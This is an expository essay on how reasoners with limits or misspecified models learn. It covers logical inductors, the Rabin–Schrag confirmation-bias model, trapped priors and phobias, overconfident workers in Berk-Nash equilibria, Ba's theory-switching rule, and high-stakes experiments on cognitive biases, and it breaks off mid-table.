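Nobody can calculate in general how long a logical inductor will take to become confident in a theorem. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any threshold below 1, a day after which the sentence's price must stay above that threshold if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price against these deadlines. If the sentence is a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price has a limit below 1, so we would eventually see the price below some threshold after the deadline for that threshold. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

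Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. With only 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, it would have about 10<sup>40</sup> combinations of prices to search. The researchers hope that simpler versions, with a limited set of fast traders, might work well in narrow areas.

The algorithm also can't be focused on a single conjecture, so anyone who wanted its estimate for one would have to let it work on everything at once. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to choices. It defines rationality for agents who make a series of decisions without knowing all the relevant mathematics, including bets on remote digits of pi and games against other agents.

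### Sentences that no proof will settle

Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, can't prove its own consistency. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to "Peano arithmetic is consistent" therefore settles strictly between 0 and 1. But the inductor becomes confident about finite versions of the claim. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day *n* to "no proof of a contradiction has *f(n)* or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as *n* increases.

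The logical induction criterion doesn't determine what probability a logical inductor will settle on for an undecidable sentence, so two inductors with the same axioms can disagree about the sentence forever, a bias that unlimited thinking doesn't remove.

A better algorithm couldn't remove the difficulty entirely, because no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain that every number has some property once it has checked all of them. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show that no formula of arithmetic can define probabilities that give 1 to every truth of arithmetic. If one did, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic can't define its own truth. If we require certainty only about what the axioms prove, formulas can define suitable probabilities, but no program can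 compute them. A logical inductor can therefore compute its prices each day, but no program can compute the coherent probabilities those prices approach.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that the market doesn't directly use words like "every" and "some", so it has no built-in link between "7 has this property" and "some number has this property". This is only partly right, because the prover will publish the fact that the first implies the second, and traders will bring prices into line with it. But the price of "some number has this property" can stay well above the price of "one of the first *n* numbers has it", however large *n* becomes.

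Paying out according to whether a sentence holds among the first *t* numbers, and letting *t* grow, wouldn't help, because "Some number is at least as large as every number" is true of any finite range but false of the numbers as a whole. The proposed alternative is to sell the right to play a game. One player defends the sentence by naming a finite set of examples, the other attacks it by naming possible counterexamples, and they continue until only a calculation remains. The sentence's price is what traders would pay for the defender's side. This lets traders bet on undecidable sentences, but the price reflects how well someone could defend the sentence with examples, which may differ from how likely it is to be true.

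### Facts that need a look at the world

The price of a sentence about an unseen coin, such as "the coin landed heads", also settles strictly between 0 and 1, and more running time won't move it towards the truth. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the prover could also publish observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image. The market would then learn from this evidence, rather than from thinking alone. In the limit, the market would assign any sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal prior assigns it.

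A logical inductor can keep finding new patterns in old observations, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit. But it finds them by trying every efficient method in turn, which explains little about how a scientist comes up with a good theory.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) objects to relying on track records even within mathematics. A logical inductor gives weight to methods that have done well so far, whereas the aim here is estimates that follow from arguments about the quantity being estimated. The approach starts by treating two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that connects them. The estimated chance that two remote digits of pi are both 7 would then be 1 in 100 from the start, without a trader having to lose money first.

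## A reader who misperceives evidence against existing beliefs

The weather forecaster always knew whether it had rained, but people often have to interpret what they see, and their existing beliefs affect how they do it. Psychologists use the term confirmation bias for the tendency to read unclear evidence as support for what one already believes. A reader with this bias can start out undecided, receive endless evidence, apply Bayes' rule correctly and still become certain of something false.

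### When misreading outweighs the evidence

Rabin and Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999) gives the example of a teacher who wonders which of two pupils, Marta or Bart, is smarter. She starts at 50-50 and receives independent signals, such as answers in class. Suppose each signal points to the smarter child 60% of the time. While she is undecided, she reads every signal correctly. Once she leans one way, she still reads supporting signals correctly, but she misreads a contrary signal as support with some fixed probability, say 25%. She doesn't know that she does this, and she conditionalizes on what she thinks she saw.

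Suppose Bart is in fact smarter, but she has come to favour Marta. Of the signals she receives, 40% favour Marta, and she misreads a quarter of the other 60%. She therefore perceives support for Marta

$$0.40+0.25\times 0.60=0.55$$

of the time. Each signal she perceives for Marta multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each one she perceives for Bart divides them by 1.5, so her confidence in the wrong child tends to grow.

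With accuracy *a* and misreading rate *m*, a wrong belief tends to grow when

$$(1-a)+ma>\frac{1}{2},\quad\text{or}\quad m>1-\frac{1}{2a}$$

When signals are right 60% of the time, the teacher will eventually abandon any wrong belief and become certain of the truth if she misreads no more than one in six contrary signals. If she misreads more than that, she may never abandon a wrong belief.

Her chance of never recovering follows from a standard result about random walks. Her lead is the number of perceived signals for her favourite minus the number against. If the lead grows with probability *y* at each step, and *y* is more than half, a lead of one will eventually fall back to zero with probability (1 − *y*)/*y*. When she favours the wrong child, *y* is 0.55, so a lead of one falls back to zero with probability 9/11 and she stays wrong forever with probability 2/11. When she favours the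 right child, she perceives support 70% of the time, so she stays right forever with probability 4/7.

Her first signal is wrong 40% of the time. From an undecided start, she therefore goes wrong for good with probability 0.4 × 2/11, or 0.073, and right for good with probability 0.6 × 4/7, or 0.343. Otherwise she returns to being undecided and starts again. In the end, she becomes certain of the falsehood with probability

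$$\frac{0.073}{0.073+0.343}\approx 0.175$$

The same calculation for other values gives these chances of ending up certain of the falsehood:

| Misreading rate | Signals right 60% of the time | Signals right 67% of the time | Signals right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 33% | 26% | 12% | 0 |
| 50% | 34% | 24% | 13% |
| 75% | 38% | 31% | 22% |

A biased prior makes the teacher more likely to stay wrong forever. If she starts out 60% sure of the wrong child, the chance rises from 17.5% to 32.5%, and if she starts out 88% sure, it rises to about 70%.

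Even an unlimited amount of weak evidence can also fail to correct a reader who misreads some of it. An unbiased reader can make up for weak signals by collecting more of them. But Rabin and Schrag prove that for any misreading rate above zero, sufficiently weak signals make a reader who starts out favoring the wrong hypothesis almost certain to keep favoring it. They doubt that people pay attention to such weak signals in practice.

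### Rereading the record

Suppose the teacher has favoured Marta since the first signal and remembers 110 signals for Marta and 90 for Bart. The teacher would put the odds that Marta is smarter at 1.5<sup>20</sup>, or about 3,300 to 1.

Someone who knew the teacher's misreading rate would draw the opposite conclusion. If Marta were smarter, the teacher should have perceived support for Marta about 70% of the time. If Bart were smarter, the figure should be about 55%, which is what the teacher remembers. Given her misreading rate, the odds are about 18,000 to 1 that Bart is smarter.

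The teacher could therefore correct herself just by thinking about the signals she remembers, if her prior allowed that she might misread them. It doesn't, so it is misspecified about her own perception. She would also need some idea of how often she misreads signals. Otherwise, if she remembered 70% of them as favouring Marta, she couldn't tell whether Marta was smarter and the misreading rate was 25%, or Bart was smarter and the rate was 50%.

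Rabin and Schrag show that readers with this bias are on average too confident, although the hypothesis they favour is still more likely to be true than false. Readers who have recently changed their minds can instead be underconfident. A teacher who favoured Bart for years and has only just switched to Marta probably missed many signs of Marta's ability during those years, so the case for Marta is stronger than the teacher thinks.

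One remedy is to divide the evidence among many readers. In the model, nobody misreads a first signal, so 1,000 people who each see one signal will all report it accurately. If each signal is right 60% of the time, the chance that most of the 1,000 signals are wrong is less than one in a billion. One person who reads all 1,000 may pass on far less information. Rabin and Schrag suggest that this may help justify having appeals heard by a panel that excludes the trial judge.

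### Trapped priors

People can sometimes reasonably let a belief affect how they read evidence. If a good pupil gives an unclear answer in an exam, a teacher can reasonably suppose that the pupil understood the question and give a higher grade. Rabin and Schrag explain that the teacher makes a mistake by then treating the higher grade as further evidence that the pupil is good, since this uses the same belief twice.

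The term "trapped prior", which dates from a 2021 essay, describes a belief so strong that even contrary evidence reinforces it. The essay's main example is a patient with a phobia of dogs who has to sit in a room with a friendly Rottweiler. The patient is so frightened that the whole experience seems dangerous. When the dog bounds over to have its head patted, the patient sees a lunge. The patient leaves with what feels like another bad experience of dogs, and is more afraid of the next dog.

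The idea comes from a theory of anxiety and depression in *Better safe than sorry* (Van den Bergh, Brosschot and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes perception as a combination of expectations and sensory input, in which the more precise of the two counts for more. For example, someone waiting for a tall friend on a dark street may mistake any tall passer-by for him. The paper proposes that people prone to anxiety take in little sensory detail when something seems threatening, so their expectations of danger dominate what they experience. This helps in the short term, because missing a real threat usually does more harm than a false alarm. But vague input gives people little reason to revise their expectations, so they stop learning.

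This could explain why a fear fades slowly, but not why a harmless dog would make it worse. Suppose we rate encounters with dogs from −10 to 10, and a patient who expects a −9 meets a harmless dog that deserves a 0. If the expectation counts for two-thirds and the senses for one-third, the patient experiences a −6, which is unpleasant but better than expected. The patient should therefore expect a slightly better encounter next time, and after enough harmless dogs, the expectation would reach zero.

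Critics of the idea also point out that exact Bayesian inference wouldn't trap anyone this way. If safe dogs are more likely to wag their tails, a wagging tail should always make a dog seem safer, however strong the prior that it is dangerous. They argue that a trapped prior must involve double-counting, like the teacher's use of the grade.

A defender can accept this and explain how the double-counting happens. Suppose a patient's prior is equivalent to having met nine dangerous dogs and one safe one, so the next dog has a 90% chance of being dangerous. It turns out to be calm, and safe dogs are three times as likely to be calm as dangerous ones. The odds that this dog is dangerous fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75%. An exact Bayesian would in effect count it as three-quarters of a dangerous dog and a quarter of a safe one, which lowers the estimate for the next dog:

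$$\frac{9+0.75}{11}\approx 0.886$$

But a 75% chance of danger is a good reason to keep away, and the patient may remember only the verdict "dangerous". If so, the count becomes ten dangerous dogs and one safe one, and the estimate rises to 10/11, or 0.909, and rises again with every further calm dog.

If this is what happens, the strength of the prior is only part of the problem, because the patient also remembers a verdict on each dog instead of the evidence. Someone who remembered how each dog behaved could meet many calm dogs and then conclude that the earlier ones were probably safe too.

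A limited reasoner can also get stuck without double-counting. If some other explanation fits well enough, such as having been lucky so far, it may never consider that dogs are safe. Its prior is then misspecified in practice.

The essay extends the idea to politics. A partisan may hear an opponent's call for "law and order" as code for something sinister, then count it as further evidence of the opponent's bad intentions. But partisans' beliefs can also diverge without any misreading, because most of what they know about politics comes from other people's reports. Someone who finds a report hard to believe can reasonably trust its source less. The physicist E. T. Jaynes showed that people who apply Bayes' rule exactly can draw opposite conclusions from the same report if they have different views of the source's honesty. Partisans may also have a motive to keep their views if all their friends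 are on the same side.

### Experiments on people who disagree

In the best-known experiment on this question, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 151 students a questionnaire in 1979 and recruited 48 of them. Half supported capital punishment and believed that it deters crime, and half opposed it and doubted that it does. All of them judged studies of deterrence, along with criticisms of those studies, and then rated the change in their views on scales from −8 to 8. Supporters reported favouring capital punishment more than before, and opponents reported favouring it less.

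Scott Plous found a similar pattern in 1991, when supporters and opponents of nuclear technology read identical accounts of the Three Mile Island accident and a false missile alert. Afterwards, 54% of supporters were more favourable to the technology and 7% were less favourable, while 45% of opponents were more hostile to it and 7% were less hostile.

Later results were more mixed. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues found that people said their attitudes had become more extreme, but measurements taken before and after didn't show the same shift. More recently, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments, one on capital punishment, and found no general tendency for people to move away from evidence they disliked.

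These later results count against the claim that contrary evidence usually backfires, but they don't rule out Rabin and Schrag's model. The teacher misreads only a quarter of contrary signals, so on average a contrary signal still moves her in the right direction, but only half as far as it should. An experiment that gave her one such signal would show no backfire. She can still end up permanently wrong because 40% of the signals she receives are misleading, and she reads all of those correctly.

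The 1979 experiment has another weakness, which Rabin and Schrag credit to Jeff Ely. The two groups already differed, so they may have had different ways of interpreting studies, whatever they currently believed. John Darley and Paget Gross avoided this problem in 1983 by creating the first impression themselves. They showed 70 undergraduates a video of a nine-year-old girl playing, in either a well-off suburb or a poor inner-city area. Half of each group also saw a second video, the same for everyone, in which she answered questions with mixed success. The students then estimated her reading level as a school grade:

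| | Suburban video | Inner-city video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First video only | 4.29 | 3.90 | 0.39 |
| Both videos | 4.67 | 3.71 | 0.96 |

Identical evidence more than doubled the difference.

An early impression can also stop people from recognizing clear evidence later. Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed about 90 people blurred pictures that slowly came into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started with a very blurred picture eventually identified it, compared with more than half of those who started with a slightly blurred one. Both groups saw the same final image. The first group saw everything the second did, plus the blurrier stages, which gave them more time to form wrong guesses.

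Professionals show a related bias. *First Impression Bias* (Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues, 2021) found that analysts' earnings forecasts were too optimistic for companies that had done particularly well in the year before the analyst began following them, and too pessimistic for companies that had done particularly badly. The negative effect was larger and lasted longer. In an experiment on financial advice, *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) found that clients use unclear signals to confirm their first impression of an adviser.

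The bias depends on evidence being open to interpretation. Rabin and Schrag cite research that found no such bias in simple visual tasks, and they expect a teacher to misjudge an ambiguous answer more readily than a multiple-choice test. Clearer evidence is therefore easier to read correctly, and if it is also more accurate, a reader must misread it more often to get stuck in a false belief. Readers can also try to correct themselves, for instance by considering the opposite view.

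### Do phobias resist evidence?

According to the 2021 essay, flooding (exposing patients straight away to what they fear most) doesn't work and can leave them more afraid. Clinical trials suggest otherwise. In a 1971 trial with 16 phobic patients, Isaac Marks and colleagues found that flooding worked better than gradual desensitization.

A gentler form of rapid treatment can also work. In the 1980s, the Swedish psychologist Lars-Göran Öst developed a single-session treatment for specific phobias that lasts up to three hours. The therapist moves through the steps quickly, but only with the patient's agreement. In a British trial with 268 children and teenagers, one session worked about as well as a longer course of cognitive behavioural therapy.

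If a few hours with real dogs can greatly reduce a phobia, the prior behind it wasn't trapped in the strict sense. A simpler reason phobias last for years is that people with a phobia of dogs avoid them and so get very little evidence.

The research that Van den Bergh and colleagues review also fits slow learning better than a complete trap. When a laboratory signal stops predicting something unpleasant, anxiety-prone people take longer to stop fearing it. They also react more fearfully to signals that have always been safe. In one study, anxious patients confused safe and dangerous signals because they perceived them differently from other people, not just because they chose to be careful. This supports the claim that fear affects perception, but Van den Bergh and colleagues say their wider theory still needs testing. They think exposure works when patients attend closely to what they fear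 without preparing to defend themselves, so it doesn't have to be gradual.

### The flood that never came

The essay also cites *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, as evidence that a failed prediction can strengthen a belief. The book describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and said that flying saucers would rescue believers. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, committed members kept their faith and tried much harder than before to win converts.

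*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed, through press releases, magazine letters and plans for a book. It broke up soon afterwards, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically.

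The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Its members regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Martin wrote the message that the group's goodness had prevented the flood only after Riecken came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Researchers who studied other failed prophecies, among Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses, generally found that conviction or recruitment declined.

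Kelly concedes that members kept defending the prophecy for several days, and found no record that Martin's two closest followers ever formally recanted. Martin and both followers continued to believe in messages from aliens. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas calls Kelly's focus on recruitment narrow and says their commitment to UFO beliefs deepened after the prophecy failed.

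When a flood predicted for a particular day doesn't come, that is almost conclusive evidence against the prediction, but only weak evidence against the existence of aliens. Martin's followers could therefore have given up the prediction and kept believing in aliens without misreading anything. If their belief in aliens grew stronger, as Gulyas says, that would need another explanation.

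## An overconfident worker who learns from results

The teacher who favoured Marta went wrong because she misread some signals. An overconfident worker can read every result correctly, apply Bayes' rule and still move away from the truth, because the worker's own choices affect the results.

### Blaming the teammate

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) describes a team member who overrates their own ability. When the team does worse than expected, this person concludes that a teammate is lazy or untalented and takes over more of the work. The team then does even worse, which seems to confirm their low opinion of the teammate.

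In the model, the worker is certain of a figure for their own ability that is too high. They use Bayes' rule to learn about something else that affects output, such as a teammate's ability, and always choose the action that currently looks best. In one version, average output is

$$a+\varphi-L(e-\varphi)$$

where *a* is the worker's ability, *φ* is the teammate's, *e* is the amount of work handed over, and *L* is the loss from handing over too much or too little.

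Suppose Nora's ability is 40 and her teammate Tom's is 60. She should hand over 60 tasks a month, matching Tom's ability, and each task above or below that number reduces output by half a unit. (The paper uses a smooth loss, but a straight-line one makes the arithmetic easier.) Together they can produce at most 100. Nora is certain that her ability is 49. She initially estimates Tom's ability correctly, so she hands over 60 tasks and expects 109, but output averages 100. She can explain this only by lowering her estimate of Tom to 54, since 49 plus 54, minus 3 for handing over six tasks too many, is 100.

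She now hands over 54 tasks, and the process repeats. Suppose each round lasts much longer than the one before, so that chance averages out and her estimate depends mostly on the latest results.

| Round | Tasks handed over | Output Nora expects | Average output | New estimate of Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 109 | 100 | 54 |
| 2 | 54 | 103 | 97 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 99 | 95 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 96.3 | 93.7 | 45.6 |
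| Eventually | 42 | 91 | 91 | 42 |

Nora ends up underrating Tom by 18, twice her error about herself. If she could not have changed the number of tasks, her estimate would have stopped at 54 and output would have stayed at 100. Acting on what she learns makes both her beliefs and her results worse, which Heidhues and colleagues call self-defeating learning. They prove that, under some technical conditions, a worker who adjusts every period and whose results are all affected by chance will almost certainly end up at this kind of resting point.

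The more a wrong choice reduces output, the further the worker's beliefs end up from the truth. If each misplaced task reduced output by 0.8 units instead of 0.5, Nora would end up estimating Tom's ability at 15, and output would fall to 64. She would have to rate Tom lower to explain the larger loss caused by her own bad decisions.

Underconfidence is less harmful. Suppose Nora is certain that her ability is only 31. She hands over 60 tasks, expects an output of 91 and gets 100, so she raises her estimate of Tom's ability to 78. She then hands over 78 tasks and expects 109, but output falls to 91, so she lowers her estimate to 66. When she hands over 66 tasks, she gets the 97 she expects. She now overrates Tom by 6, and the team loses 3 units. In this version of the model, an underconfident worker's eventual loss is always smaller than their error about their own ability, while an overconfident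 worker's loss can be any multiple of that error.

Overconfidence is harmless in some jobs. If Nora chose only how hard to work, and output depended on her effort and the sum of her ability and Tom's, she would still underrate Tom, but she would get the sum right and so choose the best level of effort.

An obvious objection is that Nora should begin to doubt her ability. The paper replies that people are very reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves. It also presents a variant of the model in which the worker starts out unsure of their ability, rather than certain of it, but overestimates their share of each result and ends up with the same two errors. People do seem to overestimate their contributions. When researchers asked married couples what share of various household chores each spouse did, the answers typically added up to more than 100%.

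### Beliefs that fit the data they produce

Nora's resting point is an example of a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept that Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. In such an equilibrium, a person's actions are the best ones given their belief, and their belief is the best-fitting one they can entertain, given the data those actions produce. As in Berk's theorem, the best fit is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, but now the divergence depends on what the person does:

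$$\sum_x \sigma(x)\,D\bigl(q^*_x \,\|\, q^\theta_x\bigr)$$

Here *σ(x)* is the share of the time the person takes action *x*, *q\*<sub>x</sub>* is the true distribution of results from that action, and *q<sup>θ</sup><sub>x</sub>* is the distribution that hypothesis *θ* predicts.

If the divergence is zero, the equilibrium is self-confirming. The person's predictions are exactly right for every action they take, though they may be wrong about actions they don't take. Nora's equilibrium is self-confirming because she expects 91 and gets 91, but if she went back to handing over 60 tasks, she would expect 82 and get 100.

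*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) gives an example without a self-confirming equilibrium. An artist can put in an effort of 0, 1 or 2, which costs him 0, 1.5 or 5. His average sales are his effort plus his talent, multiplied by the demand for art. His talent is 1 and demand is 2, so an effort of 1 is best, but he is sure that his talent is 0. When he puts in an effort of 1, he sells 4, so demand seems to be 4 and an effort of 2 looks worthwhile. When he puts in 2, he sells 6, so demand seems to be 3 and an effort of 1 looks better. He goes back and forth forever, because no single level of demand explains both results.

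He still has a Berk-Nash equilibrium. If he considers every possible level of demand and the random variation in his sales follows a bell curve, he spends four-fifths of his time on an effort of 1 and the rest on 2, and believes that demand is 3.5. He then expects average sales of 3.5 at effort 1 and 7 at effort 2, while the true averages are 4 and 6. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows how to analyse such cases by following the share of time a person spends on each action, which can settle down even if the action never does.

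Nora's belief would also pass a demanding statistical test. For each month, she could subtract the output she would have predicted from the actual output, then check whether the differences look random. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the differences will look random over an endless record, because her choices have stopped varying.

Only Nora's early months don't fit her present theory. Output averaged 100 when she handed over 60 tasks, but the theory predicts 82. Those months make up a vanishing share of an endless record, so a test of the whole record doesn't detect the mismatch. If she looked at them separately, she could discover just by thinking that something was wrong. But as long as she is certain that her ability is 49, she has to attribute the mismatch to luck.

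### A rule for switching theories

Ba's paper adds a correction rule. A person uses one theory at a time and compares it with a rival by calculating the Bayes factor:

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{probability of the data under the rival}}{\text{probability of the data under the current theory}}$$

Each theory may contain unknown quantities, such as Tom's ability, and the calculation averages over them using the person's prior. The person switches to the rival if *λ* rises above a threshold *α*, and switches back if it falls below 1/*α*. Statisticians sometimes use 20 as the threshold for strong evidence. A Bayesian would instead give every theory a probability and average the theories' predictions, but Ba thinks it implausible that people have well-defined probabilities for whole worldviews.

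Some wrong theories never lose to the truth. A theory persists against a rival if there is some chance that the person eventually settles on the theory for good. Ba proves that for any threshold above 1, a theory can persist against every possible rival, including the truth, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that a person using only that theory would have some chance of reaching and staying in. "Can persist" means that the theory persists for at least one prior that rules out none of its own possibilities. The version Ba published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026 keeps the conclusion that wrong theories can survive infinite data.

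The artist who thinks he has no talent shows why the equilibrium is necessary. His theory keeps mispredicting his sales, while a rival theory that has his talent right does not. If random variation in sales has a standard deviation of 1, the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor favoring the rival theory grows by about 0.2 per period on average. The Bayes factor passes a threshold of 20 after roughly 15 periods and a threshold of a million after roughly 70, so being stubborn only delays his switch to the rival theory.

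In a self-confirming equilibrium, by contrast, the wrong theory predicts the results as well as the truth does, so a rival theory can fit the data better only by luck. The probability that the rival gives the data, divided by the true probability, is a martingale that starts at 1, so it has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10. Suppose Nora's prior gives a probability of one half to Tom's ability being 42, and her threshold is 20. As long as she keeps handing over 42 tasks, a rival's ratio must reach 10 before she will switch, so there is at least a 90% chance that she never does.

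The equilibrium must also be stable. Ba (2025), in *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"*, gives an example in which two actions look equally good at the equilibrium belief. Chance repeatedly leads the person to take the action whose results the theory predicts wrongly, so they never settle.

A theory that fails this test can lose even to one that differs only slightly. A rival theory could take 99% of its predictions from the old theory and 1% from the truth, and the evidence favoring it over the old theory would build up without limit. But people often consider only certain kinds of change. An artist who will revise his view of demand but never of his talent may keep a badly fitting theory because none of the alternatives he considers fits better.

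### The advantage of a narrow mind

Whether a wrong theory survives also depends on how entrenched the belief is at the start. Ba proves that, apart from some technical exceptions, a theory persists against every rival only if the prior gives a total probability of at least 1/*α* to the values that support its self-confirming equilibria. If the threshold *α* is 20, that minimum is 5%.

This requirement can count against a theory that includes the truth as one possibility. Suppose someone succeeds at a task half the time. Under their theory, the success rate is 50% if they are lucky by nature and 30% if they aren't, and they start with a 4% probability of being lucky. Under a rival theory, the rate is 50% either way. The results eventually rule out 30%, but the Bayes factor in the rival's favor settles near 1/0.04, or 25, because the true rate had a starting probability of 100% under the rival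 and only 4% under their own theory. With a threshold of 20, the person switches to the rival, which does no harm in this case because the rival is true.

It can do harm when people choose where to get their news, which is one of the paper's applications. Suppose the truth lies between the left and the right. An unslanted outlet would then carry equal numbers of stories favouring each side, but a left-leaning outlet turns a fifth of the right-favouring stories into left-favouring ones, so 60% of its stories favour the left. A reader with a binary view thinks that one side must be correct and doesn't fully recognize the slant. If this reader believes in the left, 60% is just what they expect, and they keep reading the same outlet. A believer in the right has the same experience with a right-leaning outlet. Both beliefs are self-confirming, so the binary view can persist whatever prior its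 holder starts with.

Another reader understands the slant and knows that the truth may lie in between, but is initially almost certain that the left is correct. This reader might expect 80% of stories to favour the left without slant and 84% with it. When only 60% do, the binary view fits much better. Ba proves that as this reader's initial certainty approaches 100%, so does the chance that the correction rule makes them abandon their original theory, which includes the truth, and permanently adopt the binary view, which doesn't.

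### Why overconfidence lasts longer

The outcome is different if the artist thinks his talent is 2. After selling 4 with an effort of 1, he concludes that demand is only 1.33, and he stops trying. He then sells 2 and concludes that demand is 1, which fits his sales perfectly. He earns 2 per period when he could have earned 2.5 after costs. However much he overrates his talent, there is a self-confirming equilibrium, so his theory can persist. The artist who thinks he has no talent has no such equilibrium, so he eventually gives up his theory. Ba suggests that this could help explain why studies find overconfidence more often than underconfidence.

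Underconfidence corrects itself only in some cases. An artist who puts his talent at 0.5 would infer from an effort of 1 that demand is 2.67. An effort of 1 is still his best choice at that level of demand, so his belief fits his results perfectly and can persist. In this example, underconfidence corrects itself only when an artist puts his talent below about 0.14. The 2025 appendix states the result only for certain ranges of underconfidence and for choices that come in separate steps. Nora can adjust the number of tasks freely, and when she underrates herself, her belief also fits her results perfectly, so a switching rule might never correct her.

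*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba 2021), an earlier version of the paper, used investors as its example instead of news readers. Extreme pessimists about the stock market keep their money in a safe account, which pays what they expect. Extreme optimists buy shares and gradually learn what the market is like. If shares return 6% a year on average, an investor who is sure they return at most 1% never makes an investment that could prove that belief wrong, while one who is sure they return at least 10% soon does.

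This argument assumes that investors learn only from their own investments. Real pessimists can look up how the market has done without buying anything, so it applies better to questions people can answer only from experience, such as whether they would enjoy a different career.

### Evidence that nobody looks at

Nora notices everything that happens, but she stops producing informative results. Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein studied the opposite case, in which informative results keep arriving whatever a person does. As Ba describes their work, people realize their theory is wrong if they see something it makes implausible, but they pay attention only to data that are relevant according to their theory. An error that survives this way is "attentionally stable".

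Nora might make this mistake too. She is certain of her own ability, so she sees no reason to record which tasks she finished and which Tom finished. A month of records might show that she does less than she thinks. More thinking wouldn't help her later, because she can't reconsider information she never took in.

Someone who worries that the true theory is missing from their list can also hedge. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, models a person whose worry fades when a theory explains past observations well. This is generally reasonable, but in a self-confirming equilibrium the wrong theory explains the observations as well as the truth would, so Nora's worry would fade just when she had settled on the wrong theory.

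Switching is easier if people judge each theory only by the version of it that best fits past results, instead of averaging over all its versions. This rule could dislodge Nora's theory, but it would also dislodge a correct one. Ba proves that if results can take any value in a continuous range, no theory is safe from every rival, however high the threshold for switching. Even the true theory is vulnerable, because a flexible enough rival can always fit the chance variation in past results better.

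### What an experiment would change

Nora could test her theory by handing over 60 tasks again for several months. She would expect an average of 82 and get 100. If her ability were 49, that result would imply that Tom's is 54, but her results with 42 tasks imply that it is 42, so no single estimate of Tom's ability fits both. Heidhues and colleagues show that a worker who had to keep returning to two different actions, even if less and less often, would find that her theory failed for at least one of them.

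The experiment helps only if Nora is willing to doubt her own ability. Otherwise, she will look for the estimate of Tom's ability that comes closest to fitting both results. If she is willing, a third trial with 70 tasks, which would average 95, would show that her ability must be 40 and Tom's 60. Under Ba's rule, further experiments would keep raising the Bayes factor in favour of a rival theory with the right abilities, and Nora would eventually switch to it.

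But by her own theory, each month of the experiment would lower output by 9 units, and she would learn nothing she needs to know. Heidhues and colleagues also consider patient workers, who will accept a worse result now to learn something useful for later. They prove that in one class of cases, these workers end up with the same error as impatient ones. Patient workers experiment to learn about the teammate and stop once they feel sure. They never give up output to test their own ability, because they are already certain of it.

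If someone suggested the rival theory to Nora, she could design the right experiment just by thinking. She would still have to run it, or look back at her early months, to find out which theory is right. Letting people choose their own actions may not be enough to make them run such tests. In the laboratory, *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* found that giving overconfident people the chance to experiment didn't correct their beliefs and sometimes made those beliefs worse.

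## People who are given more time and larger rewards

Nora needed an experiment, or another look at her early results, to find out that she had overrated herself. Many of the mistakes that psychologists study should be easier to correct, because the question contains all the information needed to answer it. Some economists suspect that people make these mistakes only because the stakes are low, and that they would think harder and answer correctly if the stakes were high enough.

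### A month's income for a correct answer

*Cognitive Biases*, by Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, tested this idea in 2019 with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee, then two of another kind for a possible bonus. In some sessions the bonus for a correct answer was 130 shillings (about 1.30 dollars), a normal amount for a laboratory. In others, chosen at random, it was 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income.

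The questions tested four well-known biases:

- A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people say 10, but the answer is 5.
- One woman in 100 has breast cancer. A scan is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. How likely is a woman with a positive scan to have cancer? People usually guess far too high. The answer is 7.8%.
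- Four cards with a number on one side and a colour on the other show 3, 8, green and brown. Which should you turn over to check that every even number has green on its back? The answer is 8 and brown, but people often choose green or forget brown.
- How many minutes does light take to get from the Sun to Jupiter? Students first said whether the answer was above or below an "anchor", a number they had just generated from their own phone number and year of birth. People's estimates tend to stay close to such a number even when they know it is irrelevant.

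Students who got the scan or card question also answered a more familiar version of it. The familiar scan question gave counts of people instead of percentages and included a diagram. The familiar card question asked which customers in a bar to check to enforce the rule that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 18.

| Task | Seconds per question, standard bonus | Seconds per question, very high bonus | Correct, standard bonus | Correct, very high bonus |
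|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 157 | 213 | 38% | 48% |
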